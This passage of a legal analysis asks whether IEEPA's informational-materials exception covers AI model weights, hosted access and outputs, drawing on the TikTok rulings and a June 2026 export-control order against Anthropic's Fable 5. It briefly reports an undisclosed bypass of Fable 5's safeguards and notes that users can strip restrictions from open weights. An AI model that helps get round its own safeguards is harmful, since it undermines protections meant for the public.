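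In September, Nichols had referred to both the "purpose and effect" of the bans, but by December he had accepted the government's view that the test is purpose. He reasoned that "regulate" and "prohibit" both need an object, and that "directly" and "indirectly" describe how a regulator acts on it. Even indirect regulation of information must therefore be aimed at information. If a rule about something else happens to make sharing information harder, the burden is incidental and the exception does not apply. If officials cut off a company's suppliers in order to stop certain information, they are regulating that information indirectly.

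Nichols identified the purpose from the documents that officials had relied on when they made the decision, and gave little weight to what their lawyers said afterwards. He took this method from *Walsh*, the case about the importer of Cuban posters, in which the appeals court had looked at the "stated goals" of the travel limits. According to both the president's order and Commerce's internal memorandum, the goals were to keep Americans' data from China and to keep Chinese propaganda from Americans. Propaganda is plainly information, and the data counted too because the memorandum described it as including "text, images, video, and audio". So although Nichols had accepted the government's reading of "indirectly", he ruled against the government on the basis of its own documents.

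Nichols illustrated the distinction with the *New York Times*. If the newspaper were smuggling drugs along with its papers, the president might be able to shut it down without indirectly regulating the news. But if the president's aim were to keep out Russian propaganda, the exception would forbid the shutdown, even one carried out by ordering banks, ink suppliers and web hosts to stop serving the paper.

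A purpose test favours a government that drafts carefully. If the Commerce memorandum had left out propaganda and described the data only as locations and device numbers, TikTok would have had a much weaker case before Nichols, although its users would still have lost the app. Beetlestone's test avoids this problem and fits the history of the exception better. The 1994 conference report, which she quotes, says that Congress included "directly or indirectly" to give the exception a broad scope.

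Beetlestone's reading is also hard to apply, because almost any economic measure affects the flow of some information and a judge has to decide how much is too much. She accepted that the line between an indirect regulation and a "tangential" effect may be unclear, but thought a nationwide shutdown was well over it. *Walsh* binds trial judges in Washington but not in Pennsylvania, which may partly explain the difference. An AI developer with a choice of courts would have some reason to sue outside Washington, especially if the official record contained little about speech.

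### The alternative that Commerce ignored

The December ruling gave a second reason for suspending the bans, unrelated to information. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" if the agency failed to consider an obvious alternative. Commerce had concluded in its memorandum that nothing could make TikTok safe "barring a complete divestiture", meaning a sale that ended ByteDance's ownership. The officials therefore knew that a sale was a solution, and another part of the government was already negotiating one.

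Ross could have made the bans depend on the failure of those negotiations, but he did not, and he gave no reason. The government conceded at the hearing that the November bans would have started even if ByteDance had sold the business. Nichols held that TikTok was likely to win on this ground, and that this ground alone would have justified an injunction. He was less convinced by TikTok's other suggestions, such as having the American company Oracle store its users' data, because it was unclear whether they would fully meet the government's concerns.

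The government argued that courts could not review such decisions because Congress had reserved oversight of emergencies for itself. Both judges disagreed, because emergency laws give Congress a role in overseeing the declaration but do not stop courts from reviewing what an agency does under it.

This ground could help an AI developer even if its model falls outside the informational-materials exception. An agency that banned a hosted model because foreign hackers were using it would have to consider closing the hackers' accounts first, or explain why that would not be enough. But the Administrative Procedure Act applies only to agencies, so a president might avoid the duty to consider alternatives by writing the complete ban into the executive order and leaving no choices to an agency. That would not avoid the exception, because courts can still stop officials from carrying out an order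 that goes beyond the statute, as Beetlestone noted.

An agency that loses on this ground can also issue the same ban again with a better explanation. A developer that wins might delay the ban by only a few months, though even that could be valuable.

### How the cases ended

The government appealed in all three cases. In the WeChat case, it also asked to pause the injunction during the appeal and gave the judge more evidence about national security (Goldman, *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2020) and two other groups filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting the WeChat users.

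No appeals court had decided any of the cases by 9 June 2021, when President Joe Biden revoked both of Trump's orders in *Protecting Americans' Sensitive Data From Foreign Adversaries* (Biden, 2021). The new order kept the 2019 emergency in force as the basis for further measures. Two days later, the Justice Department told the appeals courts that they might have no live dispute left to decide, as Akin Gump's *Biden Issues Executive Order Redirecting and Clarifying Scrutiny* reports. Commerce withdrew its lists on 16 June. According to its Federal Register notice (2021), courts had blocked every ban before it took effect.

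The two judges' reading of the exception has limited authority because both are trial judges, and their rulings were predictions about who would probably win, made within weeks and without a trial. Nichols required a "clear showing" from TikTok, while Beetlestone needed to find only that the video makers' chances were "significantly better than negligible", the usual standard in her circuit. Because his standard was stricter, Nichols's rulings are stronger evidence of how a final judgment might have gone.

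The government did not deny that TikTok videos were information or that they crossed the border. The judges readily accepted both points, since the statute lists films and photographs. In a case about an AI model, the government would almost certainly dispute that the model was information and might also dispute that it crossed the border.

The rulings leave open some uses of IEEPA against communications companies. The legal-affairs site Lawfare read Nichols's first ruling as holding that IEEPA, by its own terms, cannot apply to "this particular sort of foreign entity", but his second ruling was more limited. He wrote that the government might have lawful options if it pursued "different regulatory objects". In 2024 Congress instead passed a separate statute about TikTok, to which IEEPA's exception does not apply.

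### From a video platform to a language model

The judges' reasoning about suppliers is the easiest part of their rulings to apply to AI. If a model's outputs count as information, the government could not avoid the exception by addressing its order to other companies. An order that barred data centres from hosting the model, or app stores from offering it, would regulate the outputs indirectly, just as the 2020 lists regulated videos. For the exception to apply under Nichols's reading, the government would also have to intend to regulate the outputs, while under Beetlestone's the effect on them could be enough.

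It is harder to say whether a language model is the kind of service the judges had in mind. Nichols described TikTok as primarily a "conduit" that passes on what its users make. A language model composes new text on request. Some of its work comes close to transmission, such as when a user in France asks an American model to find and quote a published article. But a user who asks for a business plan or a working computer program gets something no one has written before, which the government would call a service.

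The judges' reasoning about unfinished works also helps an AI developer less than it helped TikTok. A user can film a video before opening TikTok, but a model's answer does not exist until the user asks a question. Beetlestone relied on the wide circulation of TikTok videos, which reach many people in the same form. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person and reflects what that person asked for, so it looks custom-made.

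The developer's best response is that Beetlestone considered the platform as a whole. She asked whether the bans threatened the "robust exchange of informational materials", not whether each video was mass-produced. Closing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might also threaten that exchange, particularly as many of them publish what it writes. This argument is plausible, but it extends her reasoning well beyond the facts of her case. Nichols's criticism of the OFAC rule adds little support, because he objected to the rule's breadth and did not say that the exception covers work made for a single customer.

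The personal-communications exception is an even weaker basis. TikTok's users were communicating with one another, and Nichols accepted that many of their messages had no economic value. When the government argued that TikTok itself profited from those messages, he answered that telephone companies and postal services also profit from the messages they carry, so only a transfer of value between the participants should count. A chatbot provider's own system writes the reply instead of carrying a message to someone else, so a user's subscription payment arguably passes between the participants. A court might also doubt that an exchange with a computer program is a "personal" communication.

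Under Nichols's purpose test, the outcome would depend largely on why the government wanted to stop the model. Many common fears about AI are about what a model might tell people, such as how to make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. An order based on such a fear would target the content of the model's outputs, as the TikTok order partly targeted propaganda. If those outputs count as information, the government's most natural justification for the order would also be evidence that the order regulates information.

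The government would have a stronger case if it feared the model's actions rather than the information it provides. If an AI agent were breaking into a hospital's computers, an order to stop it would resemble closing the *Times* for smuggling drugs. Under Beetlestone's reading, the order could still be vulnerable if it also ended millions of ordinary conversations across the border. A narrower order that disabled the model's ability to act on other computers, but not its ability to give written answers, would have a better chance before either judge.

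The closest match to the TikTok cases would be a Chinese company's chatbot that Americans use over the internet. The government would probably have the same two worries, that the company collects Americans' conversations and that the chatbot's answers follow the Communist Party's line. Nichols treated efforts to address both worries as attempts to control information. An order against the chatbot that used the same reasoning as the 2020 orders would face the same objection, and the government's main new argument would be that a machine wrote the answers.

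## Whether weights, hosted access and outputs count as informational materials

The main dispute in an AI case would be whether the model counts as information, and the answer could differ for a file of weights, a hosted service and the text that the service sends back. A developer who relied on the exception would have to establish four premises:

1. The thing the order stops is "information or informational materials".
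2. The release would carry it into or out of the United States, as an import or an export.
3. The order would regulate or prohibit that import or export, directly or indirectly.
4. No exclusion applies, whether Congress wrote it (as with some export-controlled items) or an agency validly added it (as OFAC may have done for works that are not "fully created").

If all four are true, the president cannot use IEEPA to issue the order, however dangerous the model is. The Commerce Department could still act under export-control law, and Congress could pass a new statute.

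### The argument in the Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, sued the government on 23 June 2026 over the Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Legion claims that the order exceeds ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, quotes the complaint's claim that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion argues that the informational-materials exception rules out IEEPA as a source of that authority.

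A footnote in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint for the argument that Fable and its outputs are "arguably informational materials". Legion used Fable as a hosted service and never had the weights. But it has employees in Canada, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, and any text the model sends them from an American server crosses the border.

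A court could easily decide the case without reaching this argument. Commerce relied on export-control law, which has no informational-materials exception, so the argument matters only if the government relies on IEEPA instead. Anthropic also restored public access to Fable 5 a week after Legion sued, which may leave little for a judge to decide. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exception covers an AI model.

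The Harvard essay also calls IEEPA an "even shakier" option for the administration than the export rules. It gives three reasons: the informational-materials exception, the focus on imports in the 2019 emergency over communications technology, and the lack of a direct OFAC equivalent to the is-informed letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic. A president could probably solve the last two problems by declaring a new emergency about exports and naming the company in the order. That would leave the exception as the only lasting obstacle, but the essay claims that it covers Fable in just one hedged sentence. Elsewhere the essay describes OFAC's version of the exception as covering "preexisting" materials, which fits finished weights much better than answers a model writes on request.

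### Weights

Weights do well on the tests that courts have used so far. Ali Amirnazmi's chemical-engineering software lost protection because his company adapted it to each customer, and OFAC's rule excludes works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal. By the time a company uploads a model's weights, training is over and the file is finished. Everyone who downloads it gets the same file. (A version that the developer had trained further for one foreign customer would be bespoke, and would probably not qualify.)

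The exception applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so it should not matter whether the weights are downloaded or shipped on a disk. But that phrase does not make every computer file information, and the government would argue that weights are not information in any format.

The government would base its argument on how a model works. A computer converts the user's prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and obtains a probability for each possible next piece of text. On this view, the weights are part of a machine, because people run them and hardly anyone reads them. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on personal data, which limits the exception to "expressive material" and excludes "technical, functional" data, would support this argument. The definition does not mention AI models, but it is the closest thing to an official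 statement that weights are not covered.

The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, attacked that definition in its comments on the draft rule. It argued that Congress protected both "information" and "informational materials", and that the department's interpretation of the second term made the first redundant. Dictionaries define information to include facts and data, and some items on the statute's list, such as tapes and CD-ROMs, can hold almost anything. The ACLU also doubted that anyone could say when data becomes expressive. For example, if journalists publish the location records behind a story, the records could be functional, expressive or both.

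These are good arguments against the department's definition, but they do not fully establish that weights are information. One dictionary that the ACLU cites defines data as "factual information (such as measurements or statistics)" used for reasoning or calculation, and no single weight contains a fact. A developer could answer that the file as a whole contains facts, since a model that correctly gives the boiling point of ethanol without looking it up must have stored it somehow. It also does not matter that people need a computer to retrieve the fact, because they need one to read a CD-ROM too.

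The comparison with a CD-ROM is only partly convincing. Software that opens a compressed encyclopedia recovers the text its editors wrote. A model can recite some of its training text, but it also writes letters, programs and plans that nobody put into it. Weights are therefore both a store of knowledge and a tool for using it. Amirnazmi's software also combined a database with a planning tool, and the Third Circuit assumed without deciding that such software could qualify as informational material.

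OFAC's rules give the developer's case some support. The definition of informational materials in its Cuba rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes items subject to certain export controls, "including 'software' that is not 'publicly available'". OFAC would hardly need to exclude non-public software if software could never be informational, so the wording suggests that public software can qualify. That would favour open weights over weights that a company keeps on its servers. The evidence is modest because OFAC's wording varies. A definition from another sanctions programme, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), has the same exclusion but doesn't mention software.

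The Justice Department's explanation of its final rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), may also help. It kept the limit to expressive material, but it gives individual researchers' online posting of health data as an example of exempt expression. Such data can be as technical as anything in a set of weights. If publishing research data makes it expressive, a laboratory that posts weights alongside a research paper has a similar claim. The department also invites people who are unsure whether their data qualifies to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence before they go ahead. A developer might reasonably resent having to ask permission for something Congress exempted, but going ahead without asking would risk prosecution.

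The clearest scholarly doubts about weights come from Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, and the outputs that people use models to create, but not the weights. They are writing about free speech rather than IEEPA, but their conclusion bears on the exception because the 1994 conference report described Congress's aim as protecting information that the First Amendment covers. A judge who relied more on that history than on the words "any information" could follow Mark and Scher and exclude weights. The ACLU concedes that some bodies of data may not be speech. It adds that if data is speech, the exception bars any restriction on it, whereas under the First Amendment the government can still try to justify the restriction.

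### Whether export controls remove weights from the exception

Even if weights are information, the exception may not cover them, because Congress excluded exports that are subject to certain other controls. OFAC defines these as items controlled under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which dealt with national security, or under section 6 to the extent that the controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policies. The exclusion includes items that come under such controls after 1994, so the executive can shrink the exception by adding items to the export-control list.

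In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule did not cover open-weight models. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce rescinded the rule that May, and a listing is an unlikely basis for controlling models at present.

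A new control would raise two further questions. The first is whether controls under ECRA trigger the exclusion at all. ECRA replaced most of the 1979 act in 2018, so a developer could argue that they do not, because the exclusion is tied to the older statute. Judges would probably be reluctant to accept this argument because it would make the exclusion almost useless, but OFAC's wording does not rule it out. The Justice Department's version avoids the problem by referring only to items "controlled for export". The second question is whether a letter to one company, such as the June 2026 order, would make a model a controlled item under the exclusion. That letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses but did not specify which of those uses the models served, so it would be harder to show that the control promoted nonproliferation.

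The exclusion would give the government less power than it seems to. If export-control law already forbids sending the weights abroad, the government does not need IEEPA to forbid it too. IEEPA would mainly add power over dealings that export controls do not reach, such as payments. The exclusion also applies only to exports, so it would not help the government keep a Chinese model out of the United States.

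The developer has an advantage with weights that it lacks with a hosted service, because an order that forbids sending the file abroad directly prohibits an export. Under Judge Carl Nichols's reading of "indirectly" in the second TikTok ruling, the government might be able to defend an order aimed at something else by citing its other purpose. It cannot defend a direct ban on exporting the file that way if the file is information. The case would therefore depend almost entirely on whether weights are information, and the two sides seem about evenly matched on that question.

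### Hosted access

The Harvard essay points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and that export rules have traditionally classified cloud computing as a service. OFAC's Russia sanctions under IEEPA already restrict certain "cloud-based services". The government would argue that an order against hosted access regulates a service, much as an order against accountants regulates accounting, and that any text involved is incidental.

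Hosted access could still fall under the exception even if it is a service. A news wire is also a service, and Congress listed its product as protected. The ban on hosting TikTok did not survive, although hosting is a service too. If the text a model returns is protected information, banning the service would stop its export as effectively as banning the text itself.

A government that wanted to avoid this result would do best to target something other than text, such as an AI agent's actions on other computers or the rental of computing power, where the provider may not know what the customer is calculating. Unlike an order that closed every foreign account, an order limited to these activities would leave the ordinary exchange of questions and answers alone.

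The provider could also argue that prompts from abroad are imports of informational materials. When a Brazilian user sends a manuscript to an American server for comments, the manuscript enters the United States. It existed before the user sent it, and nobody wrote it to the provider's specifications, so it avoids the main objections to outputs. However, the exception protects imports because Americans have an interest in receiving information, and here the recipient may be a computer that deletes the text within weeks. Many prompts are also just instructions. A court would probably treat prompts as a minor part of the case unless the order singled them out.

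The status of hosted access therefore depends mainly on the status of outputs.

### Outputs

Most outputs are obviously information in the ordinary sense. An essay about the French Revolution is still information if a machine wrote it. Export law also disregards authorship. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that technical data about a missile counts as technical data whether an engineer or a model produced it, because the rules classify information by its purpose. The article makes this point to support export controls, but a government that adopted the same reasoning could hardly claim that machine-written text is not information under IEEPA.

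The harder question is whether the output was "fully created" in time. OFAC's rule refers to the date of the transaction, which could mean the day the customer subscribed or the moment the answer crossed the border. Almost none of the answers exist on the day of subscription. An answer does exist when it crosses the border, though perhaps only in part, because many services send text while the model is still producing the rest. A developer might also argue that the answer in a sense existed all along, because the weights and the prompt largely determine it. A court would probably reject that argument, since a calculator's sums are just as predetermined and nobody would say that its manufacturer has published them.

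The word "indirectly" makes the rule invalid only if the exception protects information that does not exist yet. A developer would say that stopping the sale of subscriptions indirectly prohibits the export of every answer the subscriber would have received. OFAC could reply that, if unwritten answers fall outside the exception, stopping sales does not indirectly prohibit anything the exception protects.

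There is good evidence that the exception covers works that do not yet exist when the customer pays. News wires and prepaid magazine subscriptions are exempt, although most of their stories are unwritten at that point. The TikTok rulings also support this reading, because a ban on hosting the app would mostly have stopped videos that nobody had made yet. If a court held that the exception covers only finished works, it would have to treat all of these as special cases. The fact that a model's outputs are generated after payment is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to exclude them.

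The objection that outputs are made to order is stronger. Just Security describes an answer to a prompt as "individualized content for a specific recipient", not something published to everyone. The article was discussing export law's exclusion for published information, but its description also fits bespoke material, which the Third Circuit distinguishes from mass-produced material. The article warns that future models could serve a hostile state as on-demand technical consultants, troubleshooting a design over many rounds. Sanctions have long covered that kind of help when people provide it, and the government prosecuted Virgil Griffith on that basis for his talk in North Korea.

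The developer's best answer is that nobody at the company tailors anything. The company trains one model, offers it to everyone on the same terms, and does not know what most customers will ask. Search engines also produce a different page for each query, and OFAC has exempted databases that only "search and sort" existing information. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that appear nowhere in its training data. Just Security gives this as a reason why outputs do not always count as already published, although it says many simply reproduce public information.

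A court could hold that the exception protects quotations, lists of sources and perhaps straightforward explanations of published facts, but not detailed help with one customer's project. This distinction would be faithful to the case law but difficult to apply to a service that does both in the same conversation. An order closing the whole service to foreigners would also stop the protected answers. The government might then offer a licence for a reduced service that only finds and quotes existing text, although it is doubtful that the government may require a licence for something the exception protects.

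Outputs that contain controlled military data would also lose protection, because the State Department controls that data under a separate arms-export statute, which IEEPA's exception does not limit. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute put ordinary questions to models from four leading American developers, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of defence articles. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. The arms-export controls would justify restricting particular answers, but they are a weaker reason to cut off foreign users who want help with unrelated subjects, such as Latin.

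The government probably has a slightly stronger argument on outputs because of the made-to-order objection. The timing objection alone would not be enough.

### Four hard cases

A downloadable encyclopedia most clearly counts as informational material. Its articles are finished, identical for every reader and expressive even by the Justice Department's standard. Congress also listed CD-ROMs in the exception, and in 1994 encyclopedias were commonly sold on them. Sending the same articles over the internet doesn't change their status.

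Suppose the publisher adds a chatbot that answers questions from the encyclopedia. If the chatbot finds the right article and quotes it, it is only searching and sorting, so its answers should be exempt. If it shortens or simplifies the article, the government could call the result a "substantive alteration" of existing material, but OFAC accepted style and copy editing in 2004, and a faithful summary is arguably not very different. A comparison of twenty articles, written around the user's own theory, looks much more like a commissioned report. A judge might still protect all three kinds of answer rather than try to separate them, because it would be strange if a reader in Havana could receive the article but not an explanation of it.

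The government's case is strongest against a model that writes working exploit code, meaning a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Such a program does communicate something, since a security engineer can read it to learn how the flaw works. If a magazine printed it for all its subscribers, the bespoke test would favour protection, unless export rules controlled the code. But a model that writes the program for one foreign customer, and adapts it until it works against a chosen hospital, is providing a made-to-order tool. The government would be acting to prevent the break-in, which the exception doesn't cover even on a fairly generous reading.

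Model weights that can produce exploit code may also translate poetry and explain tax law, so a ban on exporting them would block those uses too. The provider of a hosted service can block only the exploit code, but users can often remove such restrictions from open weights. The government would therefore have a stronger practical reason to ban the weights completely, but the exception does not take practical reasons into account. If the weights are informational materials, their danger cannot justify the ban under IEEPA, and if they are not, their harmless uses do not bring them under the exception.

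A model's weights could be printed as books. At 5,000 weights to the page, a model with 500 billion weights would fill 100,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each. These would be books even if no one read them, and "publications" come first on the statute's list. If the exception protects the books, it should also protect the file, because Congress said that format does not matter. To restrict the file, the government would have to argue that neither qualifies, and therefore that it may ban some books because of what readers can do with the numbers in them.

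Treating a weights file as informational material is awkward but not absurd, since tables of logarithms were also books of numbers that people used rather than read. The government could distinguish weights from those tables on the ground that each entry in a logarithm table is a true statement about a number, while a single weight means nothing without the others. A judge who found that distinction too fine would probably protect both the books and the weights file under the exception.

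### Applying the exception to the four releases

The estimates below are rough judgements. They assume that a president uses IEEPA alone to ban the release completely, and that no export control already covers the model.

| Release | Chance that the exception bars the order | What the result mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A: US company, open weights | About 50% | Whether weights are information at all |
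| B: US company, hosted worldwide | About 40% | Whether answers written on request are bespoke |
| C: US company, hosted for US persons only | Under 5% | Nothing crosses the border |
| D: Chinese company, open weights | About 60% | Whether weights are information, and why the government fears them |

A well-informed lawyer could easily put the estimate for A or B twenty points higher or lower. A new export control on weights would lower the estimate for A considerably, although the government could then use the export statute instead. The estimate for B falls if the order is narrower. An order that closed the accounts of identified hackers, or switched off a model's ability to operate other computers, would probably survive a legal challenge.

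D has a slightly stronger claim to the exception than A because the exclusion for export-controlled items does not apply to imports, and because Congress wrote the exception after customs officers seized foreign books and magazines. Under *Cernuda*, the case about Cuban paintings, Americans could also keep sharing a protected file after it arrived. The government's reasons would matter if it acted through the sites that host the file. An order aimed at Chinese propaganda in the model's answers would resemble the TikTok orders. If officials instead had evidence that the developer had hidden a flaw in the model that let outsiders take over a user's computer, they could say the order was meant to stop sabotage, and Nichols's purpose test would favour them.

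The low figure for C is the most certain of the four. The exception protects only imports and exports, and C involves neither if the users and the servers are all in the United States. Export-control law can treat disclosing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but that rule belongs to a different statute. Even if it applied, it would protect at most the answers sent to foreign users, such as a German engineer in Ohio. Moving some servers to Canada would send the developer's text across the border, but the new hosting contract would also give a foreign company an interest in the service, which the government needs to invoke IEEPA and currently lacks. The developer would do better to leave the servers where they are and argue that IEEPA never reached the release.

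## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Even if a model's weights or outputs are information, the informational-materials exception might not protect them, because it does not cover exports that certain other laws control. How that exclusion applies has been uncertain since 2018, when Congress repealed the export statute it refers to. The government did not have to resolve this question in June 2026, because it restricted two of Anthropic's models under export-control law instead of IEEPA.

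### An exclusion that refers to a repealed law

The exclusion covers exports "otherwise controlled" under section 5 (national security) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 and some controlled under section 6 (foreign policy). Its last part concerns acts that the espionage laws prohibit and would rarely matter for a commercial model.

Congress repealed sections 5 and 6 on 13 August 2018, in the same act that created ECRA. The repeal left three other sections of the 1979 act in place, according to the text on the government's publishing site, govinfo (2020). Congress did not amend the exception, which still cites the repealed sections, according to an editors' note on the customs-law site CustomsMobile. The legal database Counsel Stack has the same note for TWEA's version of the exception. Congress therefore probably overlooked these references and did not mean to cancel them.

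A developer could still argue that no export is now controlled under section 5, because section 5 no longer exists. ECRA's transition section gives this argument some support. It keeps the old regulations in force and updates references to countries listed as sponsors of terrorism under section 6(j), but it does not update the references in the exception. The developer could add that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, a rule the Supreme Court described in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019).

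The government has two good replies. ECRA (text on govinfo) generally does not "modify, repeal," or "supersede" other statutes that authorize export controls. IEEPA is such a statute, and the president would lose some power under it if the exclusion lapsed. The government could also point to past practice. The 1979 act expired in 2001, and presidents kept its regulations in force under IEEPA until 2018. Those regulations covered a great deal of technical data, so officials must have treated the exclusion as still in effect after section 5 of that act had expired.

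But that history also helps the developer. Before 2018 the export regulations depended on IEEPA, so losing the exclusion would have opened a serious gap in them. ECRA now authorizes the same controls by itself, so a court could let the exclusion lapse with little practical effect. As a compromise, a court could also limit the exclusion to the controls that ECRA inherited in 2018. The exception would then still apply to a new control on AI models.

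The statutes do not settle whether ECRA replaces the 1979 act for purposes of the exception. A court would probably hold that it does, perhaps with a two-in-three chance, because Congress more plausibly overlooked the reference to the old act than chose to widen the exception without saying so. Listing a model's weights as controlled for national security reasons would then remove the exception's protection from exports of those weights. Not everything the model writes would lose protection, since an essay on the French Revolution, for example, contains no weights. A government that wanted to restrict hosted access under IEEPA would therefore gain little from listing the weights alone.

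### From a voluntary framework to an order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

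Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Heath argued in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute. The disclaimer only prevents officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licence requirement. A separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

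Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses such letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for stated exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the requirement would last until further notice, and that Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and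 threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The EAR treat most people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents as foreign persons, so the requirement applied to visiting students in the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' nationality. If it collects that information, it could perhaps respond to another such order by excluding only foreign persons, which would turn a worldwide service like release B into something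 close to release C, the service limited to US persons.

### Two accounts of the shutdown

Both sides agree that someone had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the problem, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, he said, the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. He used the phrase "a cyber weapon" to describe the danger. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

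Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, gave a very different account. It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. According to Anthropic, the only software flaws found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It later traced the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers. It also said that Commerce's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

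Outsiders cannot fully check either account. Anthropic published more evidence, including comparisons with other models, but it was describing its own product. The government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic's two statements do not mention the request that Sacks says the company refused.

The factual dispute matters legally because, as Rozenshtein points out, Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, and the two sides disputed whether the safeguards were inadequate. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance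 to fix the problem first.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide it without a licence to listed organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

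The same day, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider release. No export-control order against OpenAI has been reported.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had strengthened the safeguard in question and promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a large amount of computing power and prompt notice of serious misuse. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, describes such promises as conditions of Fable 5's return.

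The government thus secured testing before release without having to show that any statute lets it demand such testing. The verbs that define IEEPA's powers support that demand only weakly, and ECRA was written for exports. The order only partly explains this result, because Anthropic had already let officials test Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, and its work with the government on testing went back nearly two years.

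### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither clearly supports a worldwide order. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence. That wording helps the government, but the provision applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed any such process before it treated the models as emerging technology.

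The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, works faster. Commerce can use it to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. According to S&P Global (2026), he contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but does not resolve the House members' question about section 4817.

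The main difficulty with relying on section 744.22 is the order's breadth. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used is-informed letters to restrict semiconductor sales to specific buyers in China. Here it required a licence for every foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence finding a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using such a finding to support a worldwide requirement.

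The government's best defence is probably that a hostile agency could act through an intermediary. Chinese intelligence might buy access through a front company in Norway, and the provider might never find out. But a front company in Delaware would work just as well, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict American companies. The risk of intermediaries therefore supports stricter identity checks more clearly than it supports a ban based on nationality.

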